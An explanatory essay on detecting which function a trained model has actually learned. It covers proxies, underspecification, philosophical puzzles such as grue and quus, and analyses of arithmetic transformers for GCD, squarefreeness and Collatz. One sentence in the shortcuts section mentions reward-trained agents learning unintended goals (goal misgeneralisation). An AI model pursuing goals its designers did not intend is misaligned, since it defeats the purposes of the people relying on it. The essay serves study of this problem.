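# Detecting which function a trained model has learned when it differs from the intended target

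## The intended function, the labels and the function a model computes

Supervised learning builds a program from examples. A developer collects inputs, labels each one with the wanted answer, and runs a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. The resulting program, called the trained model, gives an answer for any input of the right form, and most of those inputs were never labelled. Training does not guarantee that the answers to unlabelled inputs are the ones the developer intended, so a model can fit every example and still compute a different function.

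A function maps inputs to answers, and a predicate is a function whose answer is yes or no. The intended function is the one the designers want, and the training target is the one the labels follow on the training examples. The learned function is the one the trained model computes, over every input it could receive. A proxy is a function that agrees with the intended function on the training data but differs from it on some other inputs.

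Developers usually check a model by its test accuracy. They hold back a random part of the labelled data, train on the rest, and count how often the model answers the held-back examples correctly. Because the split is random, the test examples are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same process as the training examples. Inputs from a different process are out-of-distribution.

Most of these models are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses as input. In transformers, the networks behind today's language models, part of each layer consists of attention heads. These units carry information from one position in the input to another, so the processing of a word can depend on the words around it. Analysts can intervene in this computation as well as observe it. In ablation, they remove or overwrite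 one piece of it, such as a single head's output, and see which answers change.

### Three places where things come apart

Labels can differ from the outputs of the intended function. People make mistakes, instruments measure a proxy for the quantity of interest, and labellers who cannot check an answer write down whatever looks right. A model that reproduces such labels perfectly has learned the wrong function, and more labels from the same source will not help.

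Even correct labels constrain the model only on the inputs that have them. On other inputs, the learned function may give different outputs from the ones the designers would have specified.

An analyst's description of a model can also differ from the function the model learned. For example, an analyst might try a dozen inputs and report that the model computes a majority vote, when it actually copies one bit. The error is then in the report, whether or not the model learned the intended function.

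Distinguishing these three problems matters because they have different remedies. Bad labels need relabelling. A model that departs from the intended function outside the training set needs new examples from there, and a bad description of the model's function needs more testing. One surprising answer from a model does not show which of the three problems is present.

### Three bits, worked in full

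Suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, and the designers want a model that outputs 1 if at least two of the bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. They train it on four strings, 000, 001, 110 and 111, with the correct labels 0, 0, 1 and 1. The intended function fits these labels, but so do "copy the first bit" and "copy the second bit".

| Input | Label | Majority of ones | First bit | Second bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
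| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | none | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | none | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | none | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 101 | none | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A predicate on three-bit strings gives a yes-or-no answer for each of eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 such predicates. The labels fix four of these answers and leave four open, so 2⁴ = 16 functions fit the training data perfectly. Some have easy names, like "both of the first two bits are 1" or "at least one of the first two bits is 1", but others don't.

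Now the analyst tries 011. Majority gives 1 and "first bit" gives 0, so 011 is a distinguishing input for those two candidate functions. If the model outputs 1, "first bit" is ruled out. But "second bit" also gives 1 on 011, so an analyst who had considered only majority and "first bit" would conclude without justification that the model computes majority. The string 101 distinguishes the remaining two candidates, since majority gives 1 and "second bit" gives 0.

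Suppose the model answers 1 again. Each answer halves the number of possible functions, from 16 to 8 to 4. The remaining four include the majority function but also "at least one of the first two bits is 1". Without further assumptions, we need the model's answers to all four unlabelled strings to determine which function it computes.

Listing every function that fits the labels is easy when the inputs have three bits. With seven bits there are 128 inputs and 2¹²⁸ functions, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and labelling half of the inputs still leaves 2⁶⁴ functions that fit. A language model has too many possible inputs even to list. So in practice analysts compare a short list of candidate functions, and their conclusion depends on the assumption that the learned function, or something very close to it, is on the list.

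### Why a held-out test does not help

In all four training strings, the first two bits agree. If the process that generates the data always makes them agree, a held-out test will contain only the same four strings, and all sixteen functions will score 100%. The same problem occurs with longer strings. If strings have a hundred bits and the first two always match, a random test set will consist almost entirely of strings that were not in the training data, but "first bit" and "second bit" will still agree on every one. A bigger test set drawn in the same way would not distinguish the two functions either.

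In many cases the data does contain distinguishing inputs, but very few of them. If they make up one input in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 contains none of them about 90% of the time. Even with unlimited testing, a model that gets all of them wrong and everything else right scores 99.99%, which would satisfy most developers.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell images of stars from images of moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing because it had learned to classify by location. At least three rules would have passed the in-distribution test: classifying by shape, by location, or by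 the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). People expect the network to use shape, but the training images don't indicate that shape is the intended rule.

### The function and the algorithm

Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, a program can compute the majority of three bits by counting the ones and checking whether there are at least two. It can also compare the first two bits, returning their shared value if they agree and the third bit if they differ. Or it can look the answer up in a stored table. All three programs give the same output on each of the eight possible inputs, so comparing outputs cannot distinguish them. Examining their internals might, because only the second program has a step that compares the first two bits, and ablating that step would damage that program.

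An analyst who can check every input can determine which function a model computes without knowing its algorithm. When checking every input is impractical, knowing the algorithm lets the analyst work out the model's outputs on untested inputs. Knowing only part of the algorithm provides weaker evidence. For example, finding a component that counts ones does not show that the model computes the majority, because another component may override the count on some strings.

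### Grue, quus and the frog

Philosophers discussed versions of this problem long before anyone trained large networks. In the 1950s, Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented colour word, "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as grue if it is green before some chosen time t and blue after it. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so the two descriptions fit the observations equally well, but they imply different colours after t.

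Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on which words one starts with. A speaker who starts with "green" and "blue" needs a clause about time to define "grue". But a speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before t and green after, needs such a clause to define "green" as "grue before t and bleen after". Simplicity depends on the encoding of the three-bit strings in the same way. In the original encoding, the rules "first bit" and "second bit" are equally simple because each copies one symbol. If we replace the first bit with a marker that is 1 when the first two bits differ and 0 when they match, "second bit" still copies one symbol, but "first bit" becomes "copy the second symbol, but flip it if the marker is 1".

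Saul Kripke gives an arithmetic version of the problem in his 1982 book on Wittgenstein. His function "quus" gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If a person has never added a number as large as 57, all their past uses of the plus sign fit both addition and quus. Yet for 68 + 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. In a passage that Sider reproduces in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke's speaker concedes, "In the past I gave myself only a finite number of examples".

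According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's sceptic grants the speaker perfect knowledge of their own mind and past behaviour, then asks which of those facts made "plus" mean addition. If even perfect knowledge reveals no such fact, the sceptic concludes that none exists, which is a stronger claim than doubt about what the speaker meant.

A trained network is an easier case than Kripke's speaker. Its weights are fixed, and its output for 68 + 57 is a fact anyone can check (a set of probabilities, if the model adds randomness when choosing an answer). The learned function therefore exists whether or not anybody knows it. Kripke's difficulty still applies to the designers' intentions and to the word "addition" in an analyst's report. The designers too have considered only finitely many cases, and there may be inputs for which they never intended any particular answer. The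 word "addition" is a problem because of Kripke's reply to the proposal that meaning addition is being disposed to give sums. He redefines quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for the speaker to handle. Any physical machine has such a limit, so a network's possible answers can never fully confirm that it computes addition. Dispositions also concern what a system would do, not what it ought to do. A network that answers 124 to 68 + 57 has made an error relative to the intended function, but not relative to its learned function.

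*The paradox and the solution* (2020), a teaching handout on Kripke's text, explains why he thinks simplicity cannot decide between addition and quaddition. Simplicity helps someone choose between hypotheses about a fact, as physicists do with electrons, but the sceptic denies that there is any fact to have hypotheses about. For a trained network there is such a fact, so the appeal to simplicity has some force, and an analyst may reasonably bet on the simpler of two candidates. The bet relies on networks tending towards functions that are simple in the analyst's own terms, which is an empirical matter, and a single answer of 5 would overturn the bet.

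The case closest to training comes from biology. In *Against Darwinism*, Jerry Fodor considers a frog that snaps at flies. Where frogs live, the small black dots in the air are mostly flies, so a frog that snaps at black dots eats as well as one that snaps at flies. The frog's history therefore doesn't settle which of the two it is snapping at. Fodor calls this the disjunction problem, because "fly or black dot" fits that history as well as "fly" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known statement of the problem to a paper Fodor published in 1984.

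Fodor notes that the two readings differ over cases that did not happen. If selection favoured frogs *for* catching flies, it would not have favoured them in a world where most of the black dots were pellets. He argues that natural selection cannot settle which reading is right, since it works on actual outcomes and has no purposes. He contrasts it with a grandmother who breeds zinnias for the market. Her best-selling zinnias may also have the most elaborate roots, but she is selecting for price, because that is what she has in mind.

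The developer's purpose determines the intended function. The training procedure, however, adjusts the weights using only the model's answers and the labels on the training examples, so it cannot distinguish two properties that always occur together in those examples.

Several philosophers think biology can determine content more precisely than Fodor allows. On one theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, the frog's visual state represents whatever its visual system evolved to respond to. That system responds to small, dark, moving things regardless of their food value, so the content is "small, dark, moving thing". Theories that start from the benefit to the frog tend to give the content as "frog food". Shapiro (2022), in *Darwin and Disjunction*, rejects Fodor's premise that descriptions true of the same things are interchangeable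 here. The paper argues that a trait counts as the solution to a selection problem only under particular descriptions, and that branches of biology such as foraging theory could not otherwise state their generalisations.

If any of these replies works, it supplies a standard for judging whether a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. It does not predict whether the frog will snap. Finding that out takes an experiment, such as flicking a pellet past the frog. The theory that yields "small, dark, moving thing" already relies on such experiments, because it depends on what the visual system reacts to. Similarly, knowing what a model's training was for tells an analyst what would count as a mistake, but not which mistakes the model makes.

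### Inductive bias

Sixteen functions fit the three-bit data, but a training run is more likely to produce some of them than others. The model's inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and training procedure favours one fitting function over another.

A model's architecture can rule out some functions entirely. The simplest neural network is a single threshold unit, or perceptron, which multiplies each bit by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Such a unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions. One that it cannot compute outputs 1 on 010 and 101 but 0 on 011 and 100. Going from 010 to 011 switches the third bit on and must lower the total, so the third weight would have to be negative. But going from 100 to 101 switches the same bit on and must raise the total, so the weight would have to be positive. The other function it cannot compute has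 these four outputs reversed.

The starting weights partly determine which function a model learns. Training usually begins from random weights and proceeds by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. In every training string the first two bits are equal, so plain gradient descent adjusts their weights identically, and the difference between the two weights stays at its starting value. The strings 101 and 011 differ only in having those two bits swapped, so the unit's total for 101 exceeds its total for 011 by that starting difference. If the difference is positive, the unit can never learn "second bit", which requires a 1 on 011 and a 0 on 101. If it is negative, the unit can never learn "first bit". Which function is ruled out depends on the random seed, the number from which the computer generates the starting weights, and not on the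 labels.

Larger networks have a strong general bias towards simple functions. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) tested networks with seven binary inputs, two 40-unit hidden layers and one binary output. The researchers drew weights at random, without training, and recorded which function each network computed. Some functions had a high probability, whereas if all 2¹²⁸ possible functions were equally likely, the same one would almost never come up twice. Every high-probability function had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly means that a compression program could shorten its list of 128 outputs considerably. When the researchers trained the network on different target functions, its error on unseen inputs increased with the target's complexity.

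*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that a randomly initialised perceptron is much more likely to compute a simple function than a complex one. This is partly because functions that give nearly all inputs the same output are few but together account for a large share of the probability.

These probabilities describe networks before training. Applying them to trained networks assumes that training finds the functions that fit the data in roughly the same proportions. Even if it does, a simple function that fits may not be the intended one. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews this evidence and argues that simplicity bias explains much of the networks' success, but acknowledges that the same bias can hurt when a simpler rule works on the sample data and fails elsewhere. In the three-bit case, "first bit"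 is arguably simpler than the majority. A preference for simplicity also gives no reason to choose "first bit" over "second bit", since the two are equally simple.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

By 2020 researchers had collected enough cases of unwanted rules to treat them as one phenomenon, which Geirhos and colleagues named shortcut learning. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard tests and fails under harder conditions. In one of their examples, image classifiers had come to rely on grass to recognise cows and missed cows standing on a beach. In another, a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, partly by a metal token visible in the image, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. In their oldest case, rats that seemed to navigate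 a maze by subtle differences of colour were smelling the paint. Agents trained by reward can similarly learn unintended goals, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Inductive bias affects which shortcut a model learns. Geirhos and colleagues' star-and-moon network was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. They note that a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in the image, could not have learned to rely on location.

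In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguished two cases that discussions of shortcuts often conflate. In the first case, the unwanted rule is the best one for the training data. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink could carry information missing from the rest of the image, so a model that ignored it would have scored worse. Every well-trained model should show the same defect in this case. In the second case, the intended function scores as well as any other, but so do many rivals, and the training pipeline returns one of these functions more or less arbitrarily. D'Amour and colleagues call such a pipeline underspecified, and the characteristic sign is that identically trained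 models behave differently on data outside the training distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and the early data determine only this rate. The values β = 0.3 and D = 10 give a growth rate of 0.2 a day, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. At the epidemic's peak, about 30% of the population is infected at once with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues found fits to the same early data whose predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude, depending on the starting value of D in the fitting procedure.

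They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the time, changing only the random seed. On ImageNet, the usual benchmark, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's accuracy on the clean images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs showing familiar objects in unusual settings, the copies had similar accuracies, but two copies disagreed on 51% of the images on average, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Some of that disagreement is expected, because the copies made far more errors on ObjectNet and two wrong answers seldom coincide. The variation in accuracy on the pixelated images is harder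 to dismiss. Neither result shows which rule any particular copy had learned.

The language experiments come closer to identifying the rule a model has learned. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer language model, five times from scratch, then trained each of the five a further 20 times on a sentence-similarity task, again varying only the seeds. All 100 models did the task about equally well, with scores that correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between a model's preference and the actual share of women in each profession was 0.7 in some models and only 0.3 in others. Models trained on the same data thus relied on a gender stereotype to very different degrees,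 much as bracket-checking networks with the same training data can end up with different rules. The ordinary test scores gave almost no indication of which models relied on the stereotype more.

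## Arithmetic models whose function can be worked out from their answers

D'Amour and colleagues' experiments did not show which rule any one model followed, but researchers have found the rules that several small models trained on arithmetic follow. In arithmetic, the intended function is clear, and a computer can calculate the correct answer for any input.

Unlike the candidate functions in the three-bit example, which fitted every label, the functions that the arithmetic models learned get many training examples wrong. The labels are therefore enough to show that these are not the intended functions. The errors also help identify what a model learned, because a wrong answer often shows which calculation would have produced it.

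### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor*, Charton (2023) trained small transformers to find the GCD of two numbers between 1 and 1,000,000. Each training example contained only the digits of the two numbers as input and the digits of their GCD as the label. Charton generated new random pairs throughout training. Since there are 10¹² possible pairs, very few test pairs had already appeared in training.

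Charton tested each model on two sets of 100,000 pairs. The natural test set contains pairs drawn at random, of which about 61% have a GCD of 1 and 15% a GCD of 2, while large GCDs are rare. The stratified test set contains about 1,000 pairs for each GCD from 1 to 100. Charton reports the percentage of correct answers on the natural set and the number of GCDs, out of 100, that the model gets right on the stratified set. A model whose inputs and outputs were in base 10 scored 84.7% on the natural set and got 13 GCDs right on the stratified set.

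Charton then sorted the answers by the true GCD. This table shows some of the results for a base-2 model and a base-10 model.

| True GCD | Base-2 model's answer | Base-10 model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 30 | 2 | 10 |
| 32 | 32 | 16 |

Three rules describe almost all of the answers:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer. This holds for about 99.9% of pairs.
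2. The answer is correct only if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base.
3. For any other GCD, the answer is the largest correctly predicted GCD that divides the true one.

In base 10, the model correctly predicts the GCDs that are products of a number from {1, 2, 4, 8, 16} and a number from {1, 5, 25}. If the true GCD is 15, only 1 and 5 among these products divide it, so the model answers 5, the larger of the two.

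The base matters because the last digits of a number show whether certain primes divide it. In base 10, the last digit is enough to test for divisibility by 2 or 5, and the last two digits are enough for 4 or 25, but testing for divisibility by 3 requires all the digits. In base 30, the last digit shows divisibility by 2, 3 and 5. The base-30 model got 27 GCDs right, while the base-11 model got only 1 and 11 right. Using a larger network made almost no difference. In base 30, a model with fewer than 300,000 parameters scored 93.3% on the natural set, and one with 714 million scored 93.4%.

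The rules also predict a model's accuracy. For two large random numbers, the probability that their GCD is k is 6/(π²k²). The base-10 model is right when k is a power of 2 times a power of 5, so its expected accuracy is the sum of these probabilities over all such k. Every such k combines one power of 2 with one power of 5, which means that the sum splits into a product:

6/π² × (1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + …) × (1 + 1/25 + 1/625 + …) = 0.6079 × 4/3 × 25/24 ≈ 0.844

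The expected accuracy is therefore 84.4%, or 84.3% if we leave out the powers above 16 and 25, which the model had not learned. The measured 84.7% is slightly higher, which is unsurprising because it is the best of six runs, each with a sampling error of about 0.1 points.

Charton's appendix gives a theoretical accuracy of 88.6% for base 10, but its formula for bases with several prime factors is wrong. The error makes the rules seem to predict the model's accuracy less well than they do. For base 15, the appendix gives 80.3%, while multiplying the sums as above gives 71.2%, close to the measured 71.7%.

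The base-30 model scored 94.7% on the natural test set even though it got 73 of the first 100 GCDs wrong. The score is high because most random pairs have a very small GCD. The GCDs that the model gets right, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4, make up nearly all of the natural test set but only about a quarter of the stratified one.

Charton's base-10 model answers 1 whether the true GCD is 1, 3 or 7, so its answers give no sign that it distinguishes these cases. His evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than his conclusion from the first rule, that a model can tell whether two pairs have the same GCD.

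### Late learning and balanced data

The rules describe a model at one point in its training, and further training can change which GCDs it gets right. In one run with base 1000, the model had learned 13 GCDs after 84 epochs of 300,000 examples each. Its error then stayed flat for about 100 epochs, as if training had finished. At epoch 188 it was right on 0.2% of pairs with a GCD of 3, and five epochs later on 93%. By epoch 220 it had also learned multiples of 3 such as 6, 12 and 15, which brought the total to 22.

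Researchers call such sudden late improvement grokking. The second rule must now include small primes that do not divide the base, while the other two rules still hold. An analyst who tested the model at epoch 150 would have described it correctly, but the description would have been out of date by epoch 220.

Charton infers from the models' answers and the order of learning that they use a kind of sieve. A model first groups pairs of numbers by the divisors that are easy to read from the last digits. Each time it learns a new prime, it splits every existing group in two, separating the pairs in which both numbers are multiples of that prime from the rest. This account explains why the models learn GCDs in batches, but other algorithms could produce the same answers.

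Changing the training data improved the models. When Charton included many more small numbers, the base-10 model went from 13 correct GCDs to 48. When he also made large GCDs more common, the best models got 91 right, and the rules still described their answers. Errors at this stage were easy to predict. For example, a model that had learned 7 but not 49 answered 7 when the GCD was 49 and 14 when it was 98.

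Making every GCD from 1 to 100 equally common in training produced very erratic results with base 10. One model's accuracy on the natural test set fell from 81% at epoch 266 to 6% at epoch 267 and 4% at epoch 268. The number of GCDs it got right barely changed, but about half of them changed from one epoch to the next.

Sorting the answers again shows that the model still put the pairs into the same groups, so pairs whose GCD was 1, 3, 7 or 9 all got the same answer. That answer was 1 at epoch 266 and 73 at epoch 268. In the original training data, about 84% of the pairs in this group had a GCD of 1, so 1 was the best single answer. In the balanced data, 1 was no more common than 3 or 73, and nothing in the labels favoured one answer over another for the group.

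The third rule depends on both the training data and the divisors a model can detect. The largest learned divisor is the most common correct answer in its group as long as small GCDs are more common than large ones.

With balanced training in base 1000, the model's answers eventually stopped following the first rule too. By epoch 400, the model was giving 18 different answers to pairs with a GCD of 1, and it gave none of them more than 13% of the time. It later got 95 of the first 100 GCDs right, more than any model whose answers followed the original rules, but it was correct on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, which make up most of the natural test set.

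### Predicting whether a number is squarefree

A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 is squarefree, but 12 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function, written μ(n), is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Mathematicians know of no way to check whether n is squarefree, or to compute μ(n), that is much faster than factoring n.

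Lowry-Duda (2025) trained transformers like Charton's on both tasks in *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*. About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so a model that always answers "squarefree" is right 60.8% of the time. A network that receives n itself can soon do far better. It learns to test for divisibility by 4, then by 9, and eventually by 25, according to Lowry-Duda (2026) in *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory*. Those three tests give an accuracy of about 97%, because most numbers that have a square factor have a small one. He credits the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg with describing this as an algorithm with "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

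To see whether a model could find anything else, Lowry-Duda chose an encoding that hides divisibility by squares. He replaced each number with its remainders after division by the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541. The encoding of 25 begins 1, 1, 0, 4, which are its remainders after division by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The remainder for 2 shows whether a number is even, but not whether 4 divides it. Together, the 100 remainders identify every number in the experiment (by the Chinese remainder theorem), but recovering the number from them takes a lot of calculation.

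With this encoding, the best model was right about squarefreeness 70.64% of the time, almost ten points better than the constant answer. Lowry-Duda did not know why. One hypothesis was that the model partly reconstructed n from its remainders. He tested this by training new models on tasks that such a reconstruction would make easier:

- Models that received the remainders for ten primes could not output n.
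- Models that received all 100 remainders could not tell whether n was in the lower or upper half of the range.
- Models that received all 100 remainders did badly at finding the remainder of n after division by 4.
- Models that received the remainders for every prime except 3 could not work out the remainder for 3.

Lowry-Duda trained a model to predict whether n is squarefree from its remainders modulo the second hundred primes, 547 to 1223. The model did no better than chance, even though these remainders also identify n. This suggested that the small primes mattered most, so he trained a model on the remainders for 2 and 3 alone. It scored 70.1%, almost as much as the model trained on the first hundred primes.

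A short calculation explains this result. Doubling an odd squarefree number gives an even squarefree number, and every even squarefree number arises this way. The even squarefree numbers up to some limit therefore correspond to the odd ones up to half that limit. There are about half as many even ones as odd ones up to the same limit, so about two-thirds of squarefree numbers are odd.

Half of all numbers are odd, so the chance that an odd number is squarefree is (2/3 × 0.6079)/0.5, or about 81.06%. The chance for an even number is (1/3 × 0.6079)/0.5, or about 40.53%. The best rule that uses only parity is to answer "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. Its accuracy is:

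0.5 × 0.8106 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.4053) ≈ 0.7026

Also knowing the remainder after division by 3 does not change any of these guesses, because an odd multiple of 3 is still squarefree about 61% of the time, and an even number that is not a multiple of 3 is squarefree only about 46% of the time. Using more primes helps very little. Lowry-Duda calculates that the best rule based on divisibility by the first 25 primes is right 70.34% of the time.

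These figures explain how a model could reach about 70%, but the 100-remainder model's answers show that it did not use the parity rule. The results cover 20,000 numbers, of which 12,164 are squarefree. The parity rule would identify about two-thirds of those, or 8,109, whereas the model identified 9,473. Of the numbers that are not squarefree, the model recognised 4,654, while the parity rule would recognise about 5,940. The model must therefore have answered "squarefree" for many even numbers. This reduces accuracy only slightly if those numbers have no small odd prime factors. For example, about 48.5% of even numbers not divisible by 3, 5 or 7 are squarefree, so either answer would be right about half the time.

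In his 2026 talk, Lowry-Duda describes a faster test that needs no retraining. He scrambled parts of the input and checked whether the model's accuracy fell. It barely fell as long as he left the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 in place. The test shows which inputs the model's accuracy depends on, although individual answers may still have changed.

### Prediction and computation

Lowry-Duda thinks the main difficulty in explaining his models was perspective. When he discussed them with other mathematicians, they tended to look for algorithms that could *compute* μ(n) from the remainders. But training rewards a model for *predicting* μ(n), and any statistical regularity in the inputs can help with that. The parity rule predicts μ(n) well, although no part of it tests for square factors.

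The same distinction applies to the GCD models. When a pair has no common factor of 2 or 5, the base-10 model answers 1, which is the best guess given what it can detect and is right 84% of the time.

Lowry-Duda's best model for the full Möbius function was right 50.98% of the time, compared with 39.2% for always answering 0. When he trained a model on squarefree numbers only, so that it had to choose between +1 and −1, it did no better than guessing. The first model's gain therefore came entirely from detecting which numbers were likely to be squarefree. A model that answers 0 for even numbers and +1 for odd numbers is right about half the time, without any information about the sign.

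A theorem in *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) helps to explain why the sign is so hard to learn. It covers fully connected networks of any depth and width that receive the remainders of n when divided by each of the first d primes, each represented as a point on a circle. Training uses gradient descent with some random noise, and the number of steps and the precision of each step can grow no faster than some power of d. Under these conditions, the chance that the trained network has noticeably lower squared error than answering 0 everywhere shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/d as d grows.

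The proof relies on a symmetry. Rotating the circles that represent the remainders doesn't affect how well the network trains, so a network that could learn the Möbius function could also learn every rotated version of it. But no single pattern correlates much with these versions on average, so each training step provides almost no information about which version the labels follow. The number theory comes from Harold Davenport's 1937 theorem that the Möbius function has almost no correlation with any regular wave.

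The theorem is consistent with Lowry-Duda's results but does not cover his models. It applies when d is large enough, but does not establish whether 100 primes are enough, and it assumes a simpler network and training method. Pozdnyakov notes that a transformer with a learned encoding of its inputs does not meet the theorem's assumptions, though he expects it to fail as well.

Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic functions and learning theory*, define a class of functions that includes the Möbius function on the squarefree numbers up to R, and prove that any method able to learn every function in the class needs a number of examples proportional to R. A method that only had to learn the Möbius function might need fewer.

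### The Collatz sequence

A Collatz sequence starts from any positive whole number. If the current number n is odd, the next is (3n + 1)/2, and if n is even, the next is n/2. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained models to compute several steps at once. Given an odd number, a model must output the result of applying the odd rule until the number is even, then halving until it is odd again. Charton's talk about this work, *Mathematical Discovery*, gives the example 11 → 17 → 26 → 13. The odd rule applies twice and the halving rule once, so the correct output for 11 is 13.

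Let k be the number of times the odd rule applies, and k′ the number of halvings. The correct output is then

((3/2)^k × (n + 1) − 1) / 2^k′

For 11, this is (9/4 × 12 − 1)/2 = 13. The difficulty is that k and k′ depend on n.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 models, one for each number base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹². The best models, in bases 16, 24 and 32, were right 99.7% of the time. The base-11 model scored 37% and the base-3 model 25%. The accuracies clustered around a few values, such as 55% and 71%. During training, accuracy jumped between the same levels in different bases. Since the levels did not depend on the base, Charton and Narayanan suspected that the levels came from the Collatz sequence itself.

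When the test numbers were grouped by enough of their last binary digits, the answers in each group were either almost all right or almost all wrong. The base-11 model was right on more than 96% of numbers that ended in 001 or 1011 in binary, and on less than 1% of the others.

The binary ending matters because it determines k and k′. A number that ends in 001 has the form 8p + 1. The odd rule turns it into 12p + 2, which is even, and one halving gives 6p + 1, which is odd. Every number with this ending therefore has k = 1 and k′ = 1, and a quarter of all odd numbers end this way. In general, the share of odd numbers with a given k and k′ is 1/2^(k + k′). Adding up the shares of the groups that a model has learned gives its accuracy:

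| Pairs (k, k′) newly learned | Binary endings | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 001 | 25% | 24.8% (base 3) |
| (2, 1) | 1011 | 37.5% | 37.3% (base 11) |
| (1, 2), (3, 1) | 1101, 00111 | 56.25% | 55.4–56.9% (eight bases) |
| (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 00101, 10011, 101111 | 71.875% | 70.2–71.7% (eleven bases) |

All the models learned these groups in the same order, broadly from small values of k + k′ to large ones. Models using even bases progressed faster, because the last digits of a number in an even base contain information about its last binary digits.

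The wrong answers were just as regular. Correct outputs are always odd, but about 25% of the base-27 model's answers were even, and these made up 88% of its errors. If its errors had been random, only about half would have been even. Charton and Narayanan divided each wrong answer by the correct one, and in about three-quarters of the base-27 errors the result was exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2. In these cases, the model had applied the odd rule the right number of times but had halved too few times.

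The number of missing halvings was predictable. For k = 1, the base-27 model had learned to handle up to three halvings. When the correct number was six, it behaved as if the number were three, so its answer was 2³ = 8 times too large. When k was larger than any value the model had learned, it usually gave the answer for the largest k it had learned and a single halving. This pattern accounted for 92% of the remaining errors in base 27.

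Models in even bases made a slightly different mistake. They had learned that answers are odd, and in an even base, whether a number is odd depends only on its last digit. Many of their wrong answers therefore differed by a small odd number from a power of 2 times the correct answer. In the best models, the few remaining wrong answers were mostly within 1% of the correct one.

According to Charton and Narayanan, their rules account for more than 99% of answers when the model has learned the relevant k, and for 85% to 95% otherwise. They conclude that the arithmetic is easy for these models and that the hard part is working out how many times to repeat each step. The errors support this well, since a model that was bad at multiplication would not produce answers exactly eight times too large. Even the best models had not learned the whole function. The base-24 model failed on every test number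 with k of 11 or more, but only about one odd number in a thousand has a k that large, so these failures hardly affect a score of 99.7%.

Nobody knows how the odd-base models compute the binary endings. Charton and Narayanan trained transformers to convert numbers between bases, and nearly all of them failed to learn it. When Charton and Narayanan trained models to output k and k′ directly, the models always output 1 for both in odd bases, even though models with the same architecture had learned to distinguish several values of k and k′ as part of the full task.

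This last result shows that a model can fail to learn a subtask on its own and still learn it as part of a larger task. Lowry-Duda's failed attempts to reconstruct n are therefore only weak evidence against the reconstruction hypothesis. He calls small transformers "one-sided oracles" because a model's success shows that its inputs contain useful information about the answer, while a failure could be due to the inputs, the size of the model or the training.

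### From errors to a rule

All these studies treat the model as a black box. The analyst sorts its answers by some mathematical property, guesses a rule that fits them, and uses the rule to predict further answers, including the wrong ones. Most other research on arithmetic models, such as work on modular addition, examines the weights instead.

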